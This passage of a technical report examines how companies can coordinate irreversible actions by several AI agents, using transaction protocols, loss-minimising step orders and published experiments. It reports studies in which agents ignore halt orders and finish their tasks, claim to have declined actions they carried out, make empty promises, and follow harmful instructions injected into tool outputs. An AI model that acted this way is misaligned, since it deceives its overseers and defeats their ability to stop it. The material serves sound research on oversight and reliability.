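| Perera and colleagues | The developer, then the tool's maker, then a language model | The agent sends it |

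Cordon applies local file changes to a private copy and puts outgoing actions in an outbox. When the task is finished, it checks the changes, the outgoing actions and the information they were based on together before releasing anything. Chen and colleagues argue that most safeguards check one call at a time and so miss harm caused by several calls together. In their example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares to post the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks routine, but together they would leak the key.

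Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 risky workflows, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45, and Cordon stopped all 45 beforehand. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed the other five only afterwards. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, which makes its perfect score less impressive. On ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. In the risky workflows, having a person approve each action lengthened the average task by 23 per cent, from 25.6 seconds to 31.4.

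Cordon also restored local files after a failed step in all 15 trials, and the agent could continue each time. The simplest restore command in Git, a standard tool for tracking versions of files, left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could never continue. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials. But these trials involved only files, so they don't show that Cordon could recover a deposit.

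SagaLLM has the weakest experimental support. Chang and Geng tried it on four planning problems in March 2025 and described the resulting schedules without reporting success rates. In one problem, DeepSeek R1 failed to account for actions that had already been completed. A traffic alert arrived at 13:00, after a driver called Pat had collected two guests from the airport, but the model's new plan had Pat setting off for the airport at 13:05. A model that made the same mistake during compensation could try to reinstate a contract that nobody had cancelled. SagaLLM therefore keeps a permanent log of completed actions outside the model, which is sensible with newer models too.

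Perera and colleagues criticise SagaLLM for leaving too much to the model, which has to find the compensations, work out their inputs and write the code that runs them. Their system, RAC, records every tool call. After a failure it retries, then looks for an alternative tool, and if that fails it reverses everything in the log, starting with the latest call. RAC takes the compensation for each call from the developer's settings if it can. Otherwise it uses a label that the tool's maker can add through the Model Context Protocol, and it uses a model only as a last resort.

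Perera and colleagues compared the systems on problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In one, a machine broke down permanently, and SagaLLM kept making new plans. When run without effort limits, it used 5 million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. The researchers couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to work and had to repair it themselves, so some of these problems may come from their repaired version.

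In the problem closest to the supplier plan, an agent had to book flights for three people, then cancel the first two bookings when the third inevitably failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and an ordinary agent in none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but a more capable model evidently didn't make the cancellations reliable. In most of RAC's tests, a model had to find the compensations, although Perera and colleagues expect declared ones to be more robust.

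If the third agent's refusal reached RAC as an ordinary tool error, RAC might look for another tool to file the declaration before reversing anything. A developer would have to make RAC start the rollback immediately after a refusal, without searching for alternatives.

A model can also decide when to commit. In *Agentic Transaction*, a data-analysis agent keeps the results of a step only if they pass several checks. One check compares a small model's confidence in the agent's code with and without the evidence the agent has gathered. If the evidence makes too little difference, the agent tries again. On 104 data-science tasks, the agent scored 74.6 per cent, compared with 64.0 for Claude Code using the same underlying model. On a subset of the tasks, the agent's score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 per cent when failed steps could affect later ones.

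Those tasks took place in a workspace where the agent could easily discard a bad step. The design provides rollback or compensation only for "recoverable effects", which excludes the deposit. A confidence score also can't replace a vote, because the third agent might object to filing its declaration even when the model is confident, and correct, that the declaration is accurate.

The systems differ most in how they handle tools that nobody has described. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. The supplier plan has no tool for reinstating a cancelled contract, so RAC could treat the cancellation as harmless, reverse everything else and report a successful rollback. Perera and colleagues defend the rule with the example of a print command, which has no opposite and for which an error would only get in the way. Cordon is stricter and either blocks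 a tool with no description of its effects or records it as a violation.

The stricter approach seems right for irreversible actions, because holding back a harmless call causes some delay, while wrongly releasing a payment can cost 40,000 euros. A company could let undescribed tools run freely if they can't reach anything outside its own systems, and hold back the rest until the vote. Since few public tools carry a usable label, this would hold back many harmless calls at first. Declaring the three main tools in the supplier plan would take about 50 lines of code, based on Atomix's average of 17 lines per tool.

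## Partial execution when two actions cannot be undone

Staging holds back every irreversible action until the group has decided, but the coordinator must then release those actions one by one. In the supplier plan, the cancellation goes to the old supplier and the payment goes to the bank, and neither recipient knows about the other action. If the old supplier accepts the cancellation after a unanimous vote, and a second later the bank declines the payment because it has just frozen the company's account, the company is left without a supplier.

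Sending both requests at once doesn't prevent partial execution, because one service may accept while the other declines. The company's software can choose the order and timing, but whichever action takes effect first, the other service can still decline.

*Atomix* acknowledges that a transaction ends in what it calls a partial commit if one irreversible action succeeds and a later one keeps failing. It states that software above the tools cannot avoid this, and that sagas and the other systems it compares have the same problem. It argues that the problem can be solved only if the services themselves support two-phase commit or the reservations of Try-Confirm-Cancel. Ordinary web interfaces and mail servers support neither.

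That condition is slightly stricter than necessary. If the bank has already reserved the 40,000 euros, the old supplier doesn't have to reserve anything, because the company can cancel the contract first and then confirm the payment. A service that is certain to accept a request eventually doesn't need to offer a reservation either.

Without such services, Atomix can only limit the damage. It retries a failed release a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out and what failed. In the experiments, a failed call got three retries, with pauses that started at 50 milliseconds. That would be enough for a brief network fault but not for a frozen account. The test with 500 invalid messages doesn't measure this problem, because it counted messages that went out after a plan had already failed, while here the plan fails after the first action has gone out.

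### One pivot, then steps that can be repeated

Database researchers faced a similar problem with multidatabase systems, which give users access to data in several autonomous databases (Breitbart, Garcia-Molina and Silberschatz, *Overview of Multidatabase Transaction Management*, 1992). The owners of those databases often wouldn't change their software to support two-phase commit. Likewise, a bank is unlikely to rebuild its payment system for one customer's agents.

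Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, proposed building transactions from compensable and retriable steps. A later action can offset a compensable step. A retriable step will eventually succeed if the coordinator keeps repeating it. Paying money into an account is usually retriable, but taking money out isn't, because the balance may be too low. A transaction can also include a single step that is neither compensable nor retriable, called the pivot.

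The compensable steps run first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If something fails or an agent refuses before the pivot succeeds, the coordinator compensates for the steps already taken. The pivot's success commits the plan, and the coordinator then retries the remaining steps until they succeed.

A plan fits this pattern if it meets four conditions:

1. At most one step is neither compensable nor retriable.
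2. The steps can run in the required order. Everything before the pivot must be compensable, everything after it must be retriable, and no step may need a result that only a later step produces. If there is no pivot, some point in the order must divide the steps in the same way.
3. Each compensation is itself certain to succeed if the coordinator repeats it.
4. Nobody can refuse a step that comes after the pivot, and the service recognises a repeated request as the same one, so that it doesn't act twice.

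The supplier plan can meet these conditions if the outside services have helpful terms.

| Step | Can a later action offset it? | Is it certain to succeed if repeated? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching the truck | Yes, the company can call it back | No, the haulier may have no truck free | Before the pivot |
| Filing the declaration | Yes, if the customs office allows withdrawals | No, the office may reject it | Before the pivot |
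| Paying the deposit | No | No, the bank may decline | Pivot |
| Cancelling the old contract | No | Yes, if the company may end the contract by giving notice | After the pivot |

If the third agent refuses before the second pays, the company withdraws the declaration, calls back the truck and keeps its old supplier. After the payment, only the cancellation remains, and a simple program can keep sending the stored letter until the old supplier confirms receipt. The first agent must not be able to stop that program, or the cancellation might fail.

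Small changes in the terms can mean the plan no longer fits the pattern. If the old supplier has to consent to the cancellation, both the payment and the cancellation are irreversible and might fail, and the pattern allows only one such step. If the customs office requires the bank's payment reference, the declaration has to come after the payment, and a rejection would then leave the plan half done. A midnight deadline is also a problem, because the coordinator can't keep retrying the cancellation after that.

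Repeating a step can also produce a different result. If the old supplier receives the cancellation a day late, the contract may end a month later. No other step should rely on the earlier end date until the old supplier has confirmed it.

The protocol by Mehrotra and colleagues eliminates the blocking of two-phase commit because each service completes its step as soon as it runs, instead of staying prepared while it waits for a decision. As with sagas, other transactions can run in between, so the model needs an extra rule to ensure they see consistent data. An outside supplier doesn't follow that rule, and even inside the company, another agent might see the deposit and start ordering from the new supplier while the old contract still requires the company to buy elsewhere.

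### Committing the unprepared service last

A related technique, often called last-resource commit, applies when every service except one can prepare. Suppose the bank and the customs office both offer holds, but the old supplier doesn't. The coordinator gets both holds and then sends the cancellation to the old supplier. It confirms the holds if the supplier accepts and releases them if the supplier declines. The cancellation is the pivot here because the old supplier's answer determines whether the whole plan goes ahead.

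The procedure is most vulnerable if the coordinator crashes just after sending the cancellation. In ordinary two-phase commit, a restarted coordinator can read the outcome from its own log. Here the decision is recorded only by the old supplier, so the coordinator has to ask the supplier for it before changing the holds, which may expire in the meantime.

X/Open's *Distributed Transaction Processing* (1991), which defines XA, a standard interface between a coordinator and its databases, describes the same weakness in a simpler case. When only one participant is making changes, XA lets the coordinator request a commit without a prepare step. The participant then commits or rolls back and deletes its record of the transaction before it replies, so after some failures the coordinator may never be able to determine the outcome.

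The technique works for only one unprepared service. If the bank offered no hold either, one of the two services would have to act while the other could still decline, and the company would have to choose the order.

### Which irreversible action should go first

Suppose neither service offers a hold and either may permanently refuse its request. If the company cancels the old contract and then can't pay the new supplier, it loses 200,000 euros. If it pays the deposit and then can't cancel, it loses 40,000. The payment fails 3 per cent of the time and the cancellation 1 per cent. Assume that these failures are independent and that, if the first request fails, the company doesn't send the second and loses nothing.

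If the company cancels first, it faces a 3 per cent chance of losing 200,000 euros, an expected loss of 6,000 euros. If it pays first, it faces a 1 per cent chance of losing 40,000 euros, an expected loss of 400 euros. Both expected losses are slightly lower than this because the company never takes the second risk if the first request fails.

| Order | Chance of losing 200,000 euros | Chance of losing 40,000 euros | Expected loss per plan |
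|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel, then pay | 2.97% | 0 | 5,940 euros |
| Pay, then cancel | 0 | 0.97% | 388 euros |
| Both at once | 2.97% | 0.97% | 6,328 euros |

Paying and cancelling at the same time is the worst choice, because it exposes the company to both losses. Paying first is best, and this doesn't depend on precise estimates. With the other figures unchanged, cancelling first would be better only if a stranded deposit cost more than about 612,000 euros, or if the cancellation failed more than about 13 per cent of the time.

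The calculation extends to any number of steps. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that step *i* fails, and *L*ᵢ the loss if step *i* has taken effect but the plan stops before it is complete. Assume that these losses add up. If the company carries out the steps in the order 1 to *n* and stops at the first failure, its expected loss is the sum, over each step *k* from 2 to *n*, of

(1 − *p*₁) × … × (1 − *p*ₖ₋₁) × *p*ₖ × (*L*₁ + … + *L*ₖ₋₁).

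To find the best order, compare two neighbouring steps, *a* and *b*. Putting *a* first risks a loss of (1 − *p*ₐ)*p*ᵦ*L*ₐ, because *a* may succeed and *b* then fail. Putting *b* first risks (1 − *p*ᵦ)*p*ₐ*L*ᵦ. Swapping them doesn't change any other part of the sum. The company should therefore give each step the score

*L*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ

and carry out the steps from the lowest score to the highest. The payment scores about 1.3 million and the cancellation 19.8 million, so the payment goes first.

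If the plan also includes an import declaration that fails 5 per cent of the time and costs 2,000 euros to withdraw, the declaration's score is 38,000, which puts it before both the payment and the cancellation. Filing, paying and cancelling in that order has an expected loss of about 444 euros per plan, compared with about 17,464 euros in the reverse order.

A step that can be reversed without loss scores zero and goes first, while a step that can't fail has no finite score and goes last. The rule therefore gives the same order as the pivot pattern when a plan fits that pattern, and it also orders the steps when several are neither compensable nor retriable.

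The harm from two losses is not always the sum of the harm from each. A cancelled contract and a lost deposit might together bankrupt a company that could survive either one. In that case, the company has to estimate the loss at each possible stopping point and compare the possible orders of the steps directly. Three steps have only six possible orders.

The chance of failure should include the chance that an agent refuses when its turn comes. An agent that is likely to object late should therefore act early, unless leaving its own action in place would cause a large loss. Losses can also be non-financial. Paying first sends money to a firm that may use forced labour, and a company that cares about this should add it to the 40,000 euros.

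Retrying can greatly reduce failures, but only those caused by temporary faults. If every failed cancellation were due to a brief, independent network fault, one retry would reduce the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and the 400 euros to 4. Resending the letter won't help if the old supplier disputes the company's right to cancel.

The software has to follow the chosen order too. *Atomix* releases held actions in the order it recorded them, without comparing their costs. If the first agent calls its tool before the second, the cancellation goes out before the payment. A company using Atomix would therefore need the second agent to make its call first.

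### Heuristic outcomes

XA, which became an international standard in 1996 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Distributed Transaction Processing — The XA Specification*, allows a prepared participant to commit or roll back without waiting for the coordinator. X/Open calls this heuristic decision-making. It lets the participant unlock its records during a long outage, but it may leave the data inconsistent if some participants commit and others roll back.

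Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes* explains that some applications can't tolerate blocking, so the software lets participants end it by making their own choice. If that choice matches the coordinator's decision, there is no conflict. A person can also make the choice. Progress' *Understanding Heuristic Completion*, a product manual updated in April 2026, uses "heuristic completion" to mean an operator forcing a prepared part of a transaction to finish.

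Red Hat's *About Heuristic Outcomes* lists four outcomes for a whole transaction, and each has a rough equivalent in the supplier plan.

| Outcome | What happened | In the supplier plan |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rollback | The coordinator ordered a commit, but some or all participants had rolled back on their own | The bank released its hold on the money before the go-ahead arrived |
| Heuristic commit | The coordinator ordered a rollback, but all participants had committed on their own | All the services completed their parts before the coordinator called off the plan |
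| Heuristic mixed | Some participants committed and others rolled back | The old supplier cancelled the contract, but the bank released the money |
| Heuristic hazard | Some results are unknown, and the known ones agree | The old supplier cancelled the contract, and the bank hasn't answered |

These categories overlap. If the coordinator orders a commit and only the bank rolls back, the result fits both the first and the third definition. An operator therefore can't tell from the label alone which part is missing.

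A single participant can also report a heuristic result for its own part. Micro Focus, a software vendor, lists separate XA return codes for a part that committed, rolled back, did some of each, or may have done either. In the supplier plan, the old supplier could report a complete cancellation and the bank a complete rollback. Neither report would indicate a mixed result, so the coordinator must combine them to detect that the plan is half done.

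An XA participant that rolls back after preparing has broken a promise, whereas a bank that declines an ordinary payment never made one, so its refusal isn't a heuristic decision. Either way, the company has to sort out the result. Red Hat warns that heuristic outcomes usually need human intervention and tells developers not to write code that relies on them. MarkLogic's *Cleaning Up After Heuristic Completion* tells operators to take whatever manual steps are necessary to restore the data when a heuristic decision conflicts with the final outcome. Those steps are hard to choose without a good record of what happened.

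### What a usable record contains

An operator may have little information to work with. One Micro Focus error message contains a warning that a failure may have led to heuristic completion, a description of the transaction's state as "undefined" and advice to contact the administrator. The message is probably accurate, but an administrator who received it about the supplier plan wouldn't know whether to call the bank or the old supplier.

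*Atomix* labels an aborted effect as clean if compensation worked, leaked if an irreversible action went out before the decision to abort, and unresolved if a compensation failed or was missing. A partial commit has its own label, and its record lists the actions that went out and those that failed. For agents, the record should also separate actions that nobody attempted, which the company can safely start, from actions whose result is unknown, which it has to check first.

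Suppose the company pays first, the bank confirms, and the old supplier doesn't reply to the cancellation. The record might then look like this:

| Action | State | Evidence | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Done | Customs receipt | Withdraw it before the goods arrive |
| Deposit | Done | Bank reference | Ask the new supplier for a refund, which it may refuse |
| Cancellation | Unknown | Sent at 10:02, no reply | Ask the old supplier, then resend if it has no record of the letter |
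| Truck | Not attempted | No call in the log | Dispatch it or leave it in the yard |

The record also needs one identifier for the whole plan and one for each action, and the outside services should store them too. IBM explains that in XA, such an identifier links the coordinator's log to the participant's log, so the software or an administrator can match them after a failure. If the second agent put its action's identifier on the payment order, the company could ask the bank about that payment instead of searching for any transfer of 40,000 euros.

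If an action failed, the record should give the reason and distinguish a refusal from a technical error, so that no operator overrules a refusal by accident. The record should also name someone with the authority to choose between finishing the plan and compensating for the part already carried out, and say when each option expires.

The coordinator has to write much of this before anything goes wrong. X/Open requires it to store the commit decision and a list of the participants before it tells anyone to commit. For irreversible actions, it should also log each request just before sending it. If the coordinator then crashes, the log will show an action with an unknown result. Without that entry, it would look as if nobody had attempted the action.

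XA also requires a participant that has made a heuristic decision to keep its record until the coordinator explicitly permits deletion, even if the participant's choice matched the final decision. A restarted coordinator can request a list from each participant of everything it has prepared or completed heuristically. Most outside services offer agents nothing similar, so the company has to keep its own record until someone has checked each action with the service.

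## When AI agents refuse or stop partway

Much of this repair work would be unnecessary if agents with objections to a plan raised them before anyone acted on it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that a surgeon with concerns about an operation should decline it "rather than stopping partway through". Claude should likewise raise concerns before starting a task, because an incomplete action can sometimes do more harm than either finishing or never starting, as 110 can in the supplier plan.

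This preference about timing is much weaker than the promise a prepared participant makes. An agent can always satisfy the constitution's few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to attack power grids, by refusing. If Claude voted yes and then realised that its part would break one of them, Anthropic would want it to stop, whatever happened to the rest of the plan.

The surgeon's rule also can't help when the reason to refuse appears after work has begun. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a case where Claude, partway through a task, finds evidence that the company using it is committing a massive fraud. They prefer the most cautious response available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, over anything more drastic. They also want Claude to obey a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or stop, partly because doing nothing is rarely harmful. That is usually true of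 an agent working alone, but once the second agent has paid the deposit, doing nothing leaves the supplier plan half done.

When one Claude model directs others, it should treat their replies as information rather than instructions. A refusal from one of them is therefore only advice, as under Proxifield's rule, unless the company builds a veto into the coordinator.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) deals with the same risk mainly through planning. An agent that intends to take irreversible steps should prepare for the plan to fail or for an abrupt shutdown. It might do a dry run, or keep a record of what it has done and how to reverse it. The agent and the user also agree in advance on what the agent may do and when it must pause for approval. Any agents it delegates to must respect requests to stop.

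The agreement must include a timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new agreement. If the timer ran out between the payment and the cancellation, the agent would have to stop with only part of the work done, because OpenAI allows no exception for unapproved actions that seem to be in the user's interest. The company should therefore set the timer to leave enough time for every action after the commit decision, including retries.

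### How often refusals come late

These documents describe what the companies want, and experiments give some idea of what models do. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models harmful tasks with simulated tools. They counted a refusal as immediate if it came before any tool call, and as delayed if it came after at least one. Only a small percentage of refusals were delayed, but that percentage grew when the researchers added long stretches of irrelevant text, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

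This kind of delayed refusal may do no harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that a model may be willing to run a search but not to post the result on social media. In the supplier plan, the third agent has to read about the new supplier's factories before it can object to them. The number of calls an agent makes before refusing matters much less than whether any of them was irreversible.

The effect of the added text is more of a problem for a commit protocol, because an agent may answer the same request differently after hours of work than it would have at the start. With 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 to about 10 per cent according to the paper's abstract, although the results section describes only a halving. A rise in refusals doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.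 GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 per cent over the same range, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The models date from 2025, and random padding does not closely resemble a real work log.

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) attacked each of several four-agent teams in several ways. They used a language model to help sort the outcomes into immediate refusal, delayed refusal, failure at the harmful task, and completion of it. The table adds up their results for ten models in three arrangements of AutoGen, a software framework for running teams of agents. Each row covers 1,500 runs.

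| Where the harmful instruction appeared | Immediate refusals | Delayed refusals | Share delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 106 | 36 | 25% |
| In a request that claimed to come from someone in authority | 64 | 59 | 48% |
| In the output of a tool | 14 | 33 | 70% |

Late refusals are expected when the reason to refuse is in a tool's output, because the team sees that output only after starting work. The middle row is more worrying because almost half of the refusals came late even though the team had the whole request from the beginning. In all three rows, the teams refused in fewer than one run in ten.

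The way agents take turns may also affect when they refuse. In tests by Kavathekar and colleagues, GPT-4 agents acting in a fixed order refused 10 of 50 harmful user requests, always after a delay. When each agent chose the next one to act, they refused 19, 18 of them immediately. The researchers didn't test why, and other models show no such clear pattern. But if an agent can object only when its turn comes, a company should expect some objections to come after other agents have acted.

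These results are dated, since the models include GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The outcome codes also don't record what a team had already done when it refused. An agent may recognise a problem without refusing. In one run, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them.

### Reasons to stop that appear on the way

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including several from 2026, on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other task differs in a single detail that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing tool or two records that contradict each other. In 166 pairs, the agent can see this reason before it starts, and in the other 97 it can discover the reason only by using its tools. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a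 model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, handled just over 59 per cent of the pairs correctly, and the average was 45.7 per cent. On average, models went ahead correctly in 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have done and stopped correctly in 59.1 per cent of those they should not have done. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting.

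The type of reason mattered more than when it appeared, and reasons that appeared during the task weren't consistently harder to handle than those visible at the start. Models did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when they found conflicting evidence, where no model got more than 40 per cent of the pairs right. In the supplier plan, a certificate from the new supplier might well conflict with a news report about its factories. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 74 per cent when a task revealed an unexpected risk, which is perhaps the closest match to clear evidence of forced labour.

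Agents can fail in ways other than missing a reason to stop. Liu and colleagues also compared what agents did with what they told the user, and a coordinator would have trouble with some combinations of action and report.

| What the agent did when it should have stopped | Share of runs | What a coordinator would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% | A clear no |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% | Nothing it can safely count as a no |
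| Went ahead | 19.7% | An apparently normal result |
| Went ahead and claimed to have held back | 2.6% | A false no |

An agent that silently holds back before the vote causes only delay, because the coordinator can abort at the deadline. A false no, in which an agent acts but reports that it declined, is much worse. If the second agent paid the deposit and then reported that it had declined, the coordinator would abort, the other agents would stand down, and the plan would end as 010, with only the second agent's part done. In tasks that involved changing something, GPT-5.1 gave a false no in 10.1 per cent of the runs where it should have stopped, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6 per cent. The coordinator should therefore check a refusal against the log of tool calls before it treats that agent's part as not done.

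Some agents acted before noticing the problem. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. More often, the agent already had the information it needed. In 74 per cent of the cases where a reason to stop appeared during the task and the agent failed to stop, it had already seen that reason in a tool's output. Agents weren't noticeably more careful when their actions would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5 per cent of those tasks and in 61.8 per cent of tasks that asked only for a report.

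Many of the reasons for stopping in this benchmark, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, are closer to inability than to refusal on principle, and the benchmark counted asking the user a question as stopping. The results therefore measure whether agents notice problems more than whether they stand by an objection. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and later ones may do better, but newer models in the test weren't always better at stopping. Successive Claude models improved at it by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at stopping.

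### Getting the other agents to stop

An early refusal protects the company only if the other agents also stop. An agent waiting for a commit message doesn't have to do anything, but one that started its part early must stop when the coordinator cancels the plan.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether AI agents withdraw when asked. Agents connected to a server to do a harmless job, and the server displayed a notice asking automated agents to withdraw. Four models withdrew before running any command in 66 of 80 trials. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 of their trials, GPT-4o in 15 of 20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11 of 20. A fifth model, Llama 3.3, mostly failed to register the notice.

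In another experiment, agents were checking a server's disk space, memory and workload when they received an order to halt. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini stopped in any of the 40 trials, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average. In half of the trials, the order appeared at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and they acknowledged it every time but typically finished the job first.

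Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better on the same job, stopping in 16 of 20 trials, though it had been the least likely of the four to withdraw at the start. GPT-4o-mini always withdrew at the start but never stopped midway. So a company can't tell from an agent's behaviour before a task how it will respond to an abort later.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are old models, and finishing a disk check does no damage, so newer models, or agents handling a payment, might respond differently. Agents may also have good reason to ignore an order in a tool's output, because attackers hide instructions there. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to treat such instructions as information rather than commands. A coordinator should therefore send its abort through a channel that the agent has reason to trust, although the trials in which agents acknowledged the order suggest that this may not be enough.

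Software around the agent can enforce the halt. Munirathinam added a program that reads every tool result and ends the agent's run as soon as a halt order appears. Across six models, it stopped all 120 runs that contained an order, as it was built to do, and never stopped a run without one. Without the program, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 runs after receiving the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, but none of the other five models stopped in more than 5 of 20, including Claude Sonnet 5, which is much newer than GPT-4o.

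The proposed standard behind these experiments allows a halted agent to take only the smallest step needed to leave things safe. The agent should then report what it has done, and it may not continue just because the task is unfinished. These rules are easy to follow when checking a server, but they can conflict in an all-or-nothing plan. If the company has paid the deposit and the old contract is still running, the safest state may be the finished plan. An agent that sees only its own part can't judge that well, so the company should decide before the vote what counts as safe at each stage.

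This matters more when a program enforces the stop. The program that stopped all 120 runs allowed no further actions, not even a minimal safe step. If a company used it in the supplier plan, a separate program would have to send the cancellation or withdraw the import declaration after the agents stopped.

### What a yes vote is worth

A yes vote is a promise to act later, and models sometimes promise things they can't do. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". In the simplest setting, the model had no tools and ran only when the user wrote to it, so it couldn't send a reminder. Four small open models still promised to do what was asked, or claimed they already had, in 45.9 per cent of their replies. The automated checker used for that figure flagged some replies that people judged acceptable, and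 the researchers' most cautious estimate is 31.5 per cent.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4 per cent of replies, and usually explained that it couldn't do what the user asked. It also judged the replies, including its own. When a scheduling tool was available, it still made 1.2 per cent of its promises without the tool call needed to keep them, compared with 7.6 per cent for the small models.

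The test ended after one reply, so it doesn't show how often agents keep promises they are able to keep. Tang and colleagues cite other studies in which agents broke such promises. Their method still fits the rule that an agent should store its finished action before it votes yes, because they accept a promise only if the agent makes the necessary tool call in the same turn. A coordinator would also have to check the call's details, which wasn't part of the test.

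The researchers tried three ways to reduce empty promises. Telling the small models what their software could do between messages cut failures from 45.9 to 25.0 per cent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Instructing them to use the scheduler at once or say no reduced failures by 4.4 percentage points, but increased needless refusals by 8.8. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones reduced failures by 12.5 points and increased needless refusals by only 0.8. A coordinator can also check replies, and ask again when an agent says yes without storing an action.

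Even with the action stored, the agent may have missed a reason to refuse. The averages from Liu and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much a yes vote lowers that risk, if every failure to act in the benchmark is treated as a no vote. Suppose one plan in 20 contains a reason to stop, and an agent votes yes to 81 per cent of sound plans and 41 per cent of bad ones. A yes vote then lowers the chance that the plan is bad from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent, or to about 1.4 per cent with Opus 4.7's figures. This suggests that one agent's yes reduces the risk by perhaps half to three quarters.

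Adding more voters will help less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Three agents making independent mistakes would all miss a reason to stop only about 7 per cent of the time. But in 16 of the 263 pairs, nearly every model completed the task it should have completed, but at most one stopped when it should have, so different models often miss the same problem. And if only one of the three agents has read about the factories, the other two can't make up for its mistake.

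### Asking for objections before the vote

None of these experiments tested whether explicitly asking for objections makes agents refuse earlier, but some of the results suggest that it could. Many agents withdrew when a notice asked them to before they started, and many of those that failed to stop during a task had already seen the reason to stop. An agent that must answer a direct question about reasons not to proceed might notice one that it overlooked while concentrating on the task.

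A coordinator can also reorder the work so that agents find more of their reasons to refuse early enough. Liu and colleagues divide tools into those that only look things up, those that verify something, and those that change something. If all three agents finish looking up and verifying before any of them changes anything, they will find many reasons before the vote that they would otherwise have found partway through. The agents that cancelled the flight could have checked the instructions for the new booking first.

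Asking agents for objections may also produce needless ones, so the request needs careful wording. If each of three agents wrongly objected to 9 per cent of sound plans, about a quarter of those plans would not get a unanimous yes. As with other needless aborts, this matters most when the company can't try again. Asking each agent to name the evidence behind its objection would let someone correct a mistake and call a new vote, without sending the task to an agent that knows less.

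An agent that votes early in a long job may judge the plan differently later, as the experiments with added text suggest. The coordinator should therefore ask for objections after the agents finish their research, preferably giving each one a short summary of the plan and the evidence instead of its whole work log. The coordinator can ask again just before it records the commit decision.

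## Consent withdrawn between the vote and the action

However late the coordinator asks for objections, some time passes between the last yes vote and the last action. Suppose the company's finance director approves the 40,000-euro deposit at 9:00, the second agent votes yes at 10:00 and the payment goes out at 10:20. By then, the approval may no longer support the payment, or may never have done so:

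- The director may have withdrawn it at 10:10.
- The director may still approve, but on the basis of facts that have changed, for instance because another agent has spent the money.
- The director may have approved a payment to one account, while the agent's order names another.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give an example of outdated facts. A team can spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. A program checks both requests before either transfer goes through and allows both, so the team ends the day at 11. Both checks were correct when the program made them. The problem is worse when a person has to approve the transfer, because more can change while that person decides. The system can reserve the last credit while it waits, but it then has to turn other requests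 away. Alternatively, it can check again once the person answers, but this may overturn an approval they have just given.

A withdrawal may also fail to stop the action. Suppose the second agent has scheduled the payment with the bank for 10:20. At 10:10 the company cancels the agent's task, shuts down its process and revokes its access token. All three steps succeed, but the bank still has the order and pays. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe the same problem with queued messages and reservations. Their solution requires every service that could still act to have a "fence" that rejects anything that depends on the old approval. In scripted tests without a real provider, three runs without a fence let a scheduled action through, and two runs with one rejected it. The fence doesn't reverse anything that took effect before it was in place.

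### Five things to check when the action happens

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service carrying out an action checks consent in the same step that makes the action permanent. "Commit" here means one service completing one action, not the group's decision. The service needs a justification with the five parts below. A policy must require the grant and the binding, but it can leave out any of the other three that don't apply.

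| Part | What must be true | For the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval names this exact action | The director still approves 40,000 euros to this account |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The supplier's contract terms haven't changed |
| Dependencies | Everything that had to happen first has happened | The coordinator has recorded a commit |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The payee, amount and reference are the same |
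| Eligibility | The route to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled the second agent's task |

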